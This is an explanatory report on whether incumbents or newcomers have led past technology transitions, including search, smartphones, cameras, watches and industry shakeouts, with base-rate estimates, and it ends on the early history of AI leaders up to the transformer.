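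Google was also a late entrant in search. DEC, the former minicomputer start-up, launched AltaVista in 1995, partly to show off its fast computers. AltaVista was one of the best early search engines, but DEC never made it into a large business. Yahoo, which began as a hand-made directory of websites, attracted the most visitors. Google started in 1998 with a better way of ranking pages, based on the links between them, and by 2000 it was supplying Yahoo's search results.

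Google made its money from an idea it hadn't invented. A start-up called GoTo.com began auctioning places in its search results in 1998. Google adopted auctions for its advertisements in 2002 and also took into account how often people clicked on them. In 2004 it settled a patent lawsuit with GoTo's new owner, Yahoo, by giving it 2.7 million shares. Google's revenue grew from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004 and $66 billion in 2014.

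Amazon opened its website in 1995, after at least one other online bookshop had opened. Barnes & Noble, the largest American bookseller, followed in 1997, when Amazon's annual sales were $148 million. Amazon expanded into other products, built its own warehouses, and reached sales of $89 billion in 2014. By then it was by far the largest online retailer in the United States, but Walmart, the leader in traditional retail, still had total sales more than five times as large.

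The older telephone and cable companies did much better at selling Internet access. AOL had more than 25 million American subscribers in 2002, mostly on slow dial-up connections. Once people wanted broadband, the companies that owned wires into their homes had the advantage, and by 2014 Comcast and AT&T were the two largest providers. Which group led the Internet transition, incumbents or newcomers, therefore depends on whether one counts connections or the services that ran over them.

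Earlier winners also stayed valuable after losing a new market. In a 2024 ranking from the Mercatus Center, Apple and Microsoft were the world's two most valuable companies, at $2.9 trillion and $2.8 trillion. Google's parent, Alphabet, was fourth at $1.8 trillion, and Amazon was fifth. Microsoft did not lead in search or retailing, but it was worth more than either of the companies that did.

### Smartphones

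IBM designed the Simon, which most historians call the first smartphone. It combined a phone with a touchscreen, a calendar and email. The telephone company BellSouth began selling it in 1994 and sold about 50,000 in six months. IBM didn't develop a successor. Nokia, a Finnish company that became the largest maker of mobile phones later in the decade, introduced its first smartphone in 1996. The Canadian company Research In Motion moved from pagers into phones with its BlackBerry, which business customers bought for its secure email and small keyboard.

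Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple introduced the iPhone. Apple had previously made computers and music players. It already had an operating system it could adapt for a phone, its own shops, and millions of customers with iTunes accounts. In 2008 it opened the App Store, where outside programmers could sell software to any iPhone owner.

Google bought a small company called Android in 2005 and gave the resulting operating system to phone makers for free. Google earned its money from advertising, so it mainly needed people to use its search engine on their phones. Nokia and Research In Motion had to improve their own software while competing with an operating system that Google didn't need to charge for.

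The change took several years to appear in the established companies' results. Revenue at Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, rose from $3 billion in the year before the iPhone's launch to almost $20 billion in the year that ended in February 2011. Three years later it was below $7 billion. Nokia agreed in 2013 to sell its phone business to Microsoft for about $7.2 billion, and in 2015 Microsoft wrote off more than it had paid.

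Two newcomers, Apple and Google, controlled the smartphone operating systems. Both were diversifying entrants that were already rich when they entered. But Samsung, an incumbent that had sold mobile phones since the 1980s, adopted Google's Android and became the largest seller of smartphones. In 2014 it sold about a quarter of them, compared with Apple's 15 percent. Apple made most of the industry's profit, and Android phones made up more than 80 percent of sales. Apple was also an incumbent if the smartphone is counted as a small personal computer.

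### Digital cameras and quartz watches

An incumbent can fare badly with its own invention, as Kodak did with the digital camera, though the camera is not a general-purpose technology. Steven Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built one in 1975. It weighed about eight pounds and took 23 seconds to record a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels. Kodak patented it but kept selling film. The company's annual revenue fell from about $16 billion in 1996 to $6 billion in 2011, and it went bankrupt in 2012.

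Kodak sold digital cameras to professionals from 1991, earned more than $3 billion from digital patents after 2001, and by 2005 led the United States in digital camera sales, so the common claim that it simply ignored digital photography is wrong. But it made little or no money on the cameras. Its old profits came from film, paper and processing, which people bought repeatedly and digital cameras didn't need. Moving faster might have given Kodak a larger share of the digital camera market, but that market was much less profitable than film. It also shrank quickly, with worldwide camera shipments falling from about 121 million in 2010 to 35 million in 2015 as people took pictures with their phones instead.

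Seiko put its quartz watch on sale in Tokyo on December 25, 1969. It cost 450,000 yen, about as much as a small car, and was accurate to within about five seconds a month. Swiss companies had built quartz prototypes together in 1967 and began selling their own version in 1970, so they had the technology. But Switzerland had hundreds of small firms that specialized in mechanical parts, while Seiko made nearly everything itself and moved quickly to mass production. By the end of the 1970s, Seiko was the world's largest watch company by revenue. Employment in the Swiss industry fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to little more than 30,000 in the mid-1980s.

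Seiko and Kodak were both successful incumbents with good engineers, but the replacement effect was weak for Seiko and strong for Kodak because Seiko had much less to lose from its invention. A customer who bought a quartz watch instead of a mechanical one still bought a watch, often from the same shop, and Seiko had never depended on selling supplies afterward.

Semiconductor companies also tried to apply their chipmaking skills to watches. Texas Instruments sold a digital watch for about $20 in 1976 and cut the price to about $10 the next year. It could make chips cheaply, but so could its competitors, and buyers cared about style as well as price. Texas Instruments left the watch business in 1981.

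## What base rate do these transitions give?

Cameras and watches are too narrow to serve as precedents for a general-purpose technology. Ten of the other transitions involved such a technology or grew directly out of one, and an incumbent became the early leader in three of them. That gives a base rate of 30 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 56 percent.

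The table lists one older technology and one early leader for each transition. The transistor row includes the integrated circuit. Home receivers represent radio, and web search represents the Internet, though using browsers or online retail instead of web search would give the same answers. A question mark shows where a reasonable person could answer differently.

| Transition | Older technology | Early leader | Did the inventing organization lead? | Did an incumbent lead? | Kind of company |
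|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Watt's engine) | Newcomen engine | Boulton and Watt | Yes (?) | No (?) | Start-up (?) |
| Electric light and power | Gas lighting | Edison's companies | Yes | No | Start-up |
| Telephone | Telegraph | Bell companies | Yes | No | Start-up |
| Automobile (United States) | Carriages and bicycles | Olds Motor Works | No | No | Start-up (?) |
| Radio | Phonograph | RCA | No (?) | No (?) | Diversifying entrant (?) |
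| Transistor | Vacuum tube | Texas Instruments | No (?) | No (?) | Diversifying entrant |
| Mainframe computer | Punched-card machines | IBM | No | Yes | Incumbent |
| Personal computer | Larger computers | IBM | No | Yes (?) | Incumbent (?) |
| Internet (search) | Printed directories and closed online services | Yahoo | No | No | Start-up |
| Smartphone | Ordinary mobile phone | Nokia | No | Yes (?) | Incumbent (?) |

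Inventing organizations also led three times, in the three oldest transitions. Of the seven newcomers that led, five were start-ups and two were diversifying entrants.

### Recounting the disputable rows

Five of the ten answers about incumbents could go the other way:

- **Steam.** If the transition began with Newcomen's engine, the millwrights were incumbents that led, and the inventor didn't.
- **Radio.** RCA was an incumbent if the older technology is wireless telegraphy, because it had taken over Marconi's American business.
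- **Transistor.** The tube makers together outsold Texas Instruments in 1957.
- **Personal computer.** Apple and Tandy led before IBM entered.
- **Smartphone.** If the transition began with the iPhone, the early leader was Apple, a diversifying entrant.

The transistor row is hard to settle because different firms led in different parts of the market. Time's *Transistor Transition* reported in the late 1950s that RCA, General Electric and Sylvania dominated transistors for consumer products, while Texas Instruments was the biggest supplier of high-quality semiconductors. A decade later it was clearer who led. SemiWiki's *From Wild West to Modern Life* gives Texas Instruments, Motorola and Fairchild a combined 66 percent of the market in 1968. Klepper's figures for 1966 add up to only 42 percent, but newcomers are well ahead in both sets.

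IBM is a good choice for the personal computer because *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates the first usable machines to 1977 but the mass standard to the IBM PC in 1981. The mainframe row is the least open to dispute of the three incumbent wins, because IBM's main rival, Remington Rand, was also an incumbent.

Reversing all five answers gives four incumbent wins instead of three, because some of the changes cancel out. Making only the changes that add incumbent wins gives six, and making only those that remove them gives one.

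Whether the inventor led is disputable in the rows for steam, radio and the transistor. Marconi both invented and led if radio starts with wireless telegraphy, and the inventors of the integrated circuit led if the breakthrough that matters is the integrated circuit rather than the transistor. Depending on how these three rows are answered, the number of inventor wins ranges from two to five. Reversing all three answers gives four.

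The number of start-ups that led ranges from three to seven, depending on which companies count as start-ups and as leaders. Boulton already had a manufacturing business and Ransom Olds came from a family engine business, so their companies could count as diversifying entrants instead of start-ups. Replacing RCA with Marconi's company as the early leader in radio, and IBM with Apple in personal computers, would add two start-ups.

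### From counts to probabilities

A simple Bayesian estimate adds half a case to each side before dividing. With three incumbent wins and seven losses, the calculation is:

(3 + 0.5) / (10 + 1) = 3.5 / 11 = 32 percent

The added halves represent a weak starting belief, with the total weight of one case, that either outcome is possible. They also keep the estimate above zero when an outcome has not occurred in a small sample.

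*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the interval that goes with this estimate as one of two good choices for samples of 40 or fewer. The usual textbook formula is unreliable for samples this small. In ten trials with a true rate of 50 percent, its "95 percent" interval contains the true rate only 89 percent of the time.

The half-case method describes the unknown rate with a beta distribution, here with parameters 3.5 and 7.5, and the 90 percent interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. Software gives these directly, but Brown and colleagues also provide an approximation that anyone can work out by hand. For x wins in n cases, each limit is:

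(x + 0.5) / [n + 1 + (n − x + 0.5) × (e^(2w) − 1)]

The value of w allows for chance variation and for the lopsided shape of the distribution. For three wins in ten, it is 0.566 + 0.067 = 0.633 at the lower limit and −0.566 + 0.067 = −0.499 at the upper limit:

- **Lower limit:** 3.5 / (11 + 7.5 × 2.547) = 3.5 / 30.1 = 12 percent
- **Upper limit:** 3.5 / (11 − 7.5 × 0.631) = 3.5 / 6.27 = 56 percent

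On these assumptions, there is about a 90 percent chance that the true rate for incumbents is below half. Newcomers are therefore more likely to lead, but the interval still includes the nearly even split that Chandy and Tellis found for first sales of ordinary products.

The same method gives the other estimates, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses:

| Cases counted | Incumbent led | Inventing organization led |
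|---|---|---|
| All ten, early leader | 3 of 10: 32% (12–56%) | 3 of 10: 32% (12–56%) |
| All disputable answers reversed | 4 of 10: 41% (19–65%) | 4 of 10: 41% (19–65%) |
| Disputable answers all "yes" | 6 of 10: 59% (35–81%) | 5 of 10: 50% (26–74%) |
| Disputable answers all "no" | 1 of 10: 14% (2–33%) | 2 of 10: 23% (6–45%) |
| Strictest general-purpose technologies | 1 of 5: 25% (4–56%) | 2 of 5: 42% (13–74%) |
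| Postwar transitions | 3 of 5: 58% (26–87%) | 0 of 5: 8% (0–31%) |
| All ten, leader about 20 years after the first sale | 2 of 10: 23% (6–45%) | 3 of 10: 32% (12–56%) |

The table's strictest list uses the five examples in *AI and the Economy* (2026): the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the Internet. The automobile represents internal combustion, and the mainframe represents computers. IBM's mainframe business is the only incumbent win on this list. If information technology were dated from Intel's 1971 microprocessor, as Jovanovic and Rousseau date it, the list would have no incumbent wins.

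The date of the transition makes the biggest difference to the base rate. Incumbents led three of the five postwar transitions and none of the five earlier ones. Chandy and Tellis found a postwar reversal in the same direction for household and office products. But if the date made no difference, all three incumbent wins would fall in the same half of the sample about one time in six.

The inventors' record moved the other way. They led three of the first five transitions and none of the five postwar ones. Some of the postwar inventors were never in a position to lead. The University of Pennsylvania and the public institutions behind the Internet weren't trying to build dominant businesses, and AT&T had agreed to make transistors only for its own use. Without those three transitions, inventors led three of seven, for an estimate of 44 percent, which is a better starting point for a company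 that intends to sell what it invents.

Half of the early leaders no longer led 20 years after the first sale: Olds, RCA, IBM in personal computers, Yahoo and Nokia. In four of those five cases, the company that took over was the same type as the one it replaced, incumbent or newcomer. The exception was Compaq, a newcomer that overtook IBM. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict whether an incumbent or a newcomer will lead and still name the wrong company.

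### Evidence from the whole economy

Ten chosen cases are a poor basis for a forecast unless broader data show the same pattern. Jovanovic and Rousseau assembled stock-market records for 25,319 US companies from 1885 to 2003. They found that newly listed companies made up an unusually large share of the market's value between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977. These periods roughly match the eras they assign to electricity and information technology.

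New companies also seem to have invested more in those periods. During the electricity era, new listings were a larger share of the stock market than total investment was of the country's capital stock. The difference was greatest in the early years, when old companies would have faced the highest costs of switching. However, the small size of the stock market in the 1890s exaggerates the difference, and for most of the information-technology era the share for new listings was the smaller of the two.

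Leading companies also turned over faster. Jovanovic and Rousseau tracked the average age of the largest companies whose combined market value equaled 5 or 10 percent of GDP. If the same companies stay on top, the average rises by one year every year, as it roughly did in the two decades after the Great Depression. In both technology eras, the average age was flat or falling. General Electric joined the 5 percent group in 1913 and General Motors in 1920, followed by Microsoft in 1995 and Intel in 1996.

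IBM joined in 1955, 16 years before Jovanovic and Rousseau start the information-technology era, so the period in which they look for new companies' success excludes the clearest incumbent win in computing. A single company can also strongly affect the smaller group's average age. In 1999, Microsoft was the only company worth more than 5 percent of GDP, so the group's average age was Microsoft's age.

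Companies in the two eras also reached the stock market sooner. Intel listed 4 years after its founding and Amazon after 3, while Procter & Gamble took 92 years and Pfizer 95. New listings are therefore an imperfect measure of newcomers, since Procter & Gamble would count as a new entrant in 1929.

The evidence that young companies did better than old ones is less clear. Jovanovic and Rousseau call it "mixed, but positive overall." Over the whole period, small companies gained value about 7.5 percent a year faster than large ones, but their advantage didn't grow in the technology eras. In the early 1970s, just as the microprocessor arrived, they did worse than large companies.

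Jovanovic and Rousseau also tested whether older companies suffered most in sectors that later invested heavily in information technology. They found the opposite for share prices from 1971 to 1975. The expected pattern appeared only when they extended the period to 1990 or 1995. A similar test for the electricity era used just 56 companies and produced no significant result.

If newcomers drove adoption, sectors with more new listings should have adopted more of the new technology. The relationship was positive in both eras but statistically insignificant. New listings were associated with only 3 percent of the variation across 15 manufacturing sectors for electricity and 1 percent across sectors for information technology. With 15 sectors, even a moderately strong relationship could be hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence either way.

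The two eras may have differed in how well incumbents adapted. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that share prices fell in the early 1970s because investors realized that existing companies weren't ready for information technology and that new ones would bring it in after the mid-1980s. The oil crisis could also explain the fall, but prices fell most in the sectors that later invested heavily in the technology, which fits their account.

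*Two Technological Revolutions* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) is more favorable to incumbents. It finds that companies that listed during the spread of electricity and internal combustion created more lasting value than those that listed during the information-technology era. One reason it gives is that older companies reacted to the microcomputer relatively quickly, perhaps because they faced a greater threat of takeover. The other is that computer prices fell so fast that each group of entrants soon lost value to the next.

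The value of General Electric and General Motors lasted for decades. General Electric made up more than 2 percent of the stock market's total value by 1910 and still made up 2.1 percent in 2003. General Motors passed 4 percent by 1931 and stayed between 4 and 6.5 percent until 1965, but fell to 0.2 percent by 2003.

Research on investment supports the idea that old companies find new technology harder to adopt. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2014), in *Extensive and Intensive Investment over the Business Cycle*, found that when Tobin's Q (a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets) rises, new companies invest more and established ones invest less. Jovanovic and Rousseau attribute the difference to new equipment that doesn't work well with what established companies already own.

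Patents show a similar pattern. *Technology-Driven Market Concentration through Idea Allocation* (Ma and Yang, 2025) found that companies up to five years old received a larger share of US patents when technology was changing more radically. Even when their share peaked, they received only about 7 patents for every 100 that went to older companies. Of 54 historically important patents, 41 percent belonged to incumbents, 26 percent to start-ups and 20 percent to universities.

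The link between radical change and new companies' patents is less solid than Ma and Yang suggest. They describe it as significant in all their tests, but the effect is close to zero in a basic comparison that controls for year and technical field. It becomes large only when they use radical changes in related fields to predict how radical a field's own technology will be.

Incumbents also account for most ordinary progress. *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that defends large companies, cites research attributing most US productivity growth from 1983 to 2013 to companies improving their own products. A Cato Institute research brief (2024) reports that the very largest companies also produce influential new combinations of technologies. Both findings are compatible with newcomers leading new markets, because most growth comes from existing products.

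The economy-wide data show that new companies gained ground when general-purpose technologies spread, which supports the direction of the ten-case estimate. They can't make the estimate more precise because they don't show how often a new company led.

### Why the true uncertainty is wider

The list of transitions depends on hindsight. People remember a change as a revolution partly because famous companies fell, so the list may leave out technologies that incumbents absorbed with little disruption. The National Science Board counts chemical engineering as a general-purpose technology, but the table has no row for it. Pfizer was nearly a century old when it learned to mass-produce penicillin during the Second World War. Adding one chemical transition as an incumbent win would raise the estimate to 4.5 / 12, or 38 percent.

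The cases also depend on one another, and IBM accounts for two of the three incumbent wins. If the ten overlapping cases contain as much information as five independent ones, the evidence amounts to 1.5 wins in 5. The estimate barely changes, at 2/6, or 33 percent, but the 90 percent interval widens to 8 to 66 percent.

Most of the evidence is American as well. Steam is the only row based mainly on another country's market, and the stock-market data cover only US exchanges. The outcome of the same transition can differ between countries. In Germany, the state post office already ran the telegraph and went on to build the telephone network, so the telegraph incumbent led that transition, unlike in the United States.

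## How many companies are left once a new industry settles?

Knowing whether an incumbent or a newcomer will lead doesn't tell a forecaster how many rivals the leader will have. In many new industries, dozens or hundreds of companies enter within a few years and then most of them leave, often while sales are still growing. Economists call this fall in numbers a shakeout. Steven Klepper and several coauthors counted the producers in these American industries year by year:

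| Industry | Producers at the peak | Producers later | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles | 272 in 1909 | 9 in 1941 | 97% |
| Tires | 278 in 1922 | 49 in 1950 | 82% |
| Television sets | 92 in 1951 | 15 in 1974 | 84% |
| Lasers | 172 in 1996 | 87 in 2007 | 49% |

Penicillin had a shakeout too, from a much smaller peak of about 30 producers in the early 1950s.

The peak number of companies depends on how many tiny ones a source lists. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) uses an almanac that records only about 55 car makers at the peak, but the number rose and fell in much the same way.

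### Television sets

Americans began buying television sets in large numbers after the Second World War. Klepper and Kenneth Simons found that 177 American companies had started making them by 1989. The number of active producers peaked in 1951, then fell to 38 by 1958 and 15 by 1974. Americans bought far more sets in 1974 than in 1951, so weak demand can't explain the decline.

Of the 177 companies that entered the television industry, 53 had made radios. Their skills carried over to television, and none of the other 124 ever won a significant share of the market. RCA licensed its television patents to competitors, as it had done in radio, so patents alone can't explain why those 124 stayed small. Klepper reports in his slides that 265 companies made radios when the television industry began. The larger and more experienced ones, and those that made radios for the home, were the most likely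 to enter television and lasted the longest.

The surviving American companies faced little threat from start-ups, but they lost the market to foreign competitors. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Japanese makers such as Sony, Matsushita and Hitachi replaced the vacuum tubes in their color sets with transistors and later with integrated circuits. These solid-state sets had fewer parts, broke down less often and were easier to assemble by machine. Motorola began selling a nearly all-transistor color set in 1967, so American companies had the technology, but most switched more slowly. Matsushita bought Motorola's television business in 1974. By the end of the 1980s, Zenith was the last large American-owned maker, and the South Korean company LG took control of it in 1995.

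Solid-state electronics was probably not the only cause. Japanese wages were lower at first. Zenith also accused its Japanese rivals of conspiring to sell at a loss, but the Supreme Court found that claim implausible in 1986.

The Japanese companies were newcomers only to the American market. Sony and Matsushita had made radios and grown large in Japan before they challenged American companies in the United States. An industry that has closed to start-ups may therefore still be open to large foreign companies.

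### Why large early companies pull ahead

Klepper's explanation starts from the fact that a company can apply the same research to every unit it makes. A process that saves $1 a set is worth $10,000 a year to a company that makes 10,000 sets, and $100,000 to a company that makes 100,000. In his paper on the car industry, Klepper describes a company's average cost in roughly this way:

average cost = c − a × g(r)

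Here c is a cost that all companies share, r is the company's research spending and g(r) is the saving per unit that the research produces. Each extra dollar of research saves less than the one before. The number a measures how productive the company's researchers are, which depends on its experience before it entered. The company's profit is then:

profit = (price − average cost) × Q − r − m

Q is the company's output, and m is the cost of expanding, which rises steeply if the company grows too fast. More research pays until the last dollar spent on it saves one dollar across the company's whole output, which happens when a × g′(r) × Q = 1. The larger Q is, the more research a company can profitably do.

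Suppose that making a set costs $100 before any new research, that a is 1 and that the saving per set is 0.02 times the square root of research spending. Two companies that each choose the most profitable amount of research would then have these costs:

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Sets per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Research spending | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Saving per set | $2 | $20 |
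| Research cost per set | $1 | $10 |
| Total cost per set | $99 | $90 |

At a price of $105, both companies make money. The large one earns more on each set, so it has more reason to expand, and expanding pushes the price down. At $95, it still earns $5 a set, but the small company loses $4 a set and leaves. A new company that started with 10,000 sets would also lose money, so companies stop entering.

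Copying doesn't save the small company, even though Klepper assumes that everyone can copy an improvement for free one period later. Both would start the next period with a cost of $80, but the large company would again reduce its total cost by $10 and the small one by only $1. Better researchers would help, but to match the large company's costs, they would have to save about 3.2 times as much per set with the same spending.

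The model leaves out some ways a small company could survive, such as selling its inventions to a larger company or making a product for customers the large companies don't serve. It also doesn't predict how many companies will be left when the shakeout ends.

Its main prediction, that early entrants last longer, has held up well. *Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly* (Klepper, 2002) found this pattern among makers of cars, tires, televisions and penicillin. *The Making of an Oligopoly* (Klepper and Simons, 2000) found that earlier and larger tire makers survived longer mainly because of how age and size affected their technology. This supports Klepper's explanation over the alternative that early entrants last longer because the best companies enter first.

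### Tires and the rival explanations

Buenstorf and Klepper report in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* that the United States had 157 producers of car tires in 1917 and that another 249 companies entered by 1922. More than half of these entrants lasted less than five years. The shakeout left 122 producers by 1929, although the industry's output kept growing.

Jovanovic and MacDonald's *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994) attributes the shakeout to a single invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, which blended rubber with chemicals. In their account, a major invention attracts new companies but also raises the most efficient size for a factory, and companies that fail to adopt it have to leave. They found that the number of cars sold didn't explain the shakeout.

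The mixer may be too small a change to explain so many failures. Buenstorf and Klepper point out that tire making had five stages with similar costs, and the mixer was used in only one. An outside supplier also sold it in several sizes, so smaller tire makers could buy one.

Buenstorf and Klepper consider the cord tire more important. It had strong parallel threads instead of woven fabric. The threads rubbed together less, so the tire stayed cooler and lasted longer. In 1917 only ten companies made cord tires, which accounted for 10 percent of sales, and their future was uncertain. Newcomers could hope to win customers from established companies that stayed with fabric.

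By 1922 cord tires made up almost half of production. Firestone had found a better way to make rubber stick to the cords, which led to a softer "balloon" tire that unexpectedly lasted much longer. By 1925 nearly all new tires used cord. Large companies had the most to gain from research on cord tires, so a technology that had helped newcomers enter the industry later strengthened its leaders. The four largest companies had 79 percent of the market by 1931.

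Another theory, from James Utterback and Fernando Suárez, is that a shakeout begins when buyers settle on a dominant design. Companies that can't make the standard product efficiently then drop out. The cord tire fits this theory fairly well, but the car industry doesn't. Utterback and Suárez identified the enclosed steel body of 1923 as the car's dominant design, but by Klepper's count the number of car makers had been falling since 1909. Researchers could choose an earlier design, such as Ford's Model T of 1908, but the theory is hard to test if they can pick the design after they know when the shakeout began.

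Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared theories of shakeouts in the car, tire, television and penicillin industries. They concluded that some early entrants gradually became dominant, partly through innovation, and that neither particular inventions nor dominant designs set off the shakeouts.

Klepper's explanation fits penicillin and televisions less well than cars and tires. If large companies do ever more research to cut costs, improvements in production methods should increase over time in all four industries. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, they increased for many years in cars and tires, but in televisions and penicillin they were greatest at the start and then declined. Klepper and Simons still thought that large companies' advantage in research fit the evidence best overall, provided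 that it included research on new products.

Companies can also misjudge how many others will enter. *Endogenous shakeouts* shows that this uncertainty alone can produce a large and sudden shakeout. The uncertainty may help explain why so many of the tire makers that entered between 1917 and 1922 failed quickly, but it doesn't explain why earlier entrants did better.

### Lasers, a shakeout that came late

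The number of American laser makers grew for about 35 years, from 1961 to 1996. For most of that time, different kinds of laser had different customers. Carbon-dioxide lasers could cut thick metal, excimer lasers were useful in eye surgery, and helium-neon lasers read bar codes. Research on one kind did little to improve the others. More than half of the companies that entered by 1994 made only one of the nine main types.

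*Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure* (Klepper and Thompson, 2003) describes such an industry as a collection of submarkets. A company grows by entering new submarkets and leaves the industry when its last one disappears. A large company has little advantage in research because it can't use what it learns about one product to improve another.

Around 1988, engineers began using semiconductor lasers to power solid-state lasers. *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution* argues that this joined several submarkets. The new power sources were up to 20 times smaller than the lamps they replaced, and they made solid-state lasers efficient enough to produce colors that had previously required a gas or dye laser. Solid-state lasers rose from 2 percent of non-semiconductor lasers produced in 1994 to 40 percent in 2007.

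The number of American producers fell by half between 1996 and 2007, while worldwide sales grew by about 20 percent a year. A company's date of entry made no clear difference to its survival before 1988, but after that, later entrants left sooner. This is good evidence for Klepper's explanation, because if early entrants had simply been better companies, they should have had an advantage from the beginning. The collapse in telecommunications spending after 2000 probably drove out some companies as well.

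Large companies later began to buy each other. Nogee's *Goodbye Rofin and Newport…* reports that Coherent, one of the industry's two longtime leaders, agreed to buy Rofin-Sinar for $942 million, a month after MKS Instruments agreed to buy Newport for $980 million. Newport already owned Spectra-Physics, the other longtime leader.

### How common are shakeouts?

Researchers disagree about whether a shakeout is the normal outcome. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, report that most industries have one, and that it tends to come sooner where technology improves faster. The personal computer industry had a shakeout after reaching a peak of 286 companies in 1987, according to Open University's *Live fast, die young*. That number is close to the peak for cars.

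But Xiaoyang Li's *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough* (2024) found that shakeouts were the exception across the US economy over the past 40 years. Older studies mostly chose well-known manufactured products, whereas Li looked in every industry for long periods of unusually high entry, treated these as signs of a breakthrough, and then checked whether the number of companies fell. Li argues that shakeouts were uncommon because most of the breakthroughs came in industries where companies gained little from size or accumulated experience.

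Li's finding is a reason not to assume that every new industry will shrink to a few companies. It is weaker evidence about industries with very high research costs, because Li's data would not include a breakthrough that a handful of large companies introduced without a rush of new entrants.

Shakeouts can also be hard to recognize while they are happening. *Abandoning Innovation in Emerging Industries* describes "mini shakeouts" in many twentieth-century industries, in which the number of companies fell sharply, then recovered and later peaked. A forecaster who saw the first fall could easily have thought the industry had settled.

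Some digital markets concentrated quickly. Beraja and Buera note that Windows had about 90 percent of the market for personal-computer operating systems roughly a decade after such systems appeared. In their model, small companies enter a new industry partly because they hope to become large. When success would make a company vastly more efficient than its small rivals, many companies enter and nearly all of them leave once a few have succeeded, whereas the number of companies changes much less when success brings only a small advantage.

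Beraja and Buera also examined 155 American digital and AI industries, using data on companies that had raised venture capital. In almost all of them, the number of active companies had peaked only recently, so most had not yet had a full shakeout. In the median industry, a company at the 90th percentile for size was about 40 times as large as one at the 10th percentile, compared with 33 times for car makers at their peak. In their model, a larger size gap implies a sharper shakeout.

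The comparison is rough because it measures car makers by cars sold and digital companies by employees. The employment data come in broad bands, and the highest covers 251 to 10,000 people, so very large companies may look much smaller than they are. The study is therefore some reason to expect concentration, but not a basis for predicting how many companies will remain in each industry.

### What predicts two, five or many survivors?

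The economist John Sutton developed a theory in the 1990s that does give numbers. It is easiest to begin with an industry in which every company pays the same fixed cost, f, to enter. If buyers spend a total of S and N equal companies compete by choosing how much to produce, a standard model gives each company a profit of S/N² before it pays the fixed cost. Companies keep entering until that profit only just covers f, so:

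N = √(S / f)

A market supports more companies as it grows. One worth 100 times the cost of entry supports 10 companies, and one worth 400 times that cost supports 20.

This changes if companies can attract customers by spending more on quality, through research or advertising. A larger market makes the extra spending worthwhile, so the cost of competing rises along with sales. The rising cost of training AI models may be an example. Suppose that a product of quality u has a fixed cost of f × u^β, and that buyers would pay twice as much for a product of twice the quality. The number of companies then settles where:

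(N − 1)² / N = β / 2

Market size has dropped out of the equation. If sales quadruple, each company spends four times as much on quality, and the number of companies stays the same. What matters is β, which measures how quickly the cost rises as quality improves:

| Companies that survive | β | Cost of doubling quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 times as much |
| 3 | 2.7 | 6 times as much |
| 5 | 6.4 | 84 times as much |
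| 10 | 16.2 | About 75,000 times as much |

Few companies are left when quality is cheap to improve, because they spend a large share of their revenue trying to outdo each other and only a few can cover the cost. There is room for more companies if each improvement is very expensive, since they stop improving sooner.

The exact number of survivors depends on how companies compete. More can survive if they collude on prices than if they compete fiercely on them. Sutton therefore emphasized the lowest level of concentration a market can have.

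An industry is likely to have many survivors if customers want different things and research on one product doesn't improve the others, as with lasers before 1988. Sutton found a similar situation in flowmeters, which measure how fast a liquid moves through a pipe. Electromagnetic meters work only with liquids that conduct electricity, so even an excellent one can't measure the flow in an oil pipeline.

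The need for compatibility can reduce the number of companies to one or two. Windows users could run programs written for other Windows users, so a rival needed a good collection of programs as well as a good operating system. Sutton's equation doesn't include this advantage, so it would predict too many companies in such a market.

The equation also covers only companies that compete on quality. Smaller ones can survive alongside them by selling cheap or specialized products. Nine car makers were left in 1941, but three of them, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, had made more than 80 percent of cars since the early 1930s.

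## Have incumbents or newcomers led in AI so far?

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI are newcomers, while Google is an incumbent if chatbots replace web search. Newcomers have done better so far, but they rely on established companies for money, chips and cloud services, which makes AI harder to classify than most earlier transitions.

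### From a university contest to the transformer

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large number of simple calculations. With five guesses per photograph, their network missed the right label 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. The three founded a company, which Google bought in 2013. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up whose program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

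Google was already building large neural networks of its own. Jeff Dean, who led much of that work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an early one ran on 16,000 processor cores and was trained on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. No one had labeled the cats in those frames, but one of the network's artificial neurons came to respond to pictures of cats. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that he had ignored the project at first, because everyone who trained in the 1990s "knew that AI didn't work." By January 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin* (2017), he was saying that it touched every one of Google's main projects.

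Later that year, eight Google researchers published the transformer. Earlier language networks mostly processed a passage one word at a time, whereas a transformer can compare all the words at once, using a method called attention to calculate which ones matter most to the meaning of each. Transformers can be trained efficiently on chips that do many calculations in parallel, which made much larger models practical.

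Noam Shazeer, one of the eight people who wrote the transformer paper, told Fortune (2024) that it "came out to crickets." Brin said in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that Google didn't take the transformer very seriously or invest enough in the computing power to scale it up. Google patented the design after publishing it but hasn't publicly tried to stop rivals from using it.

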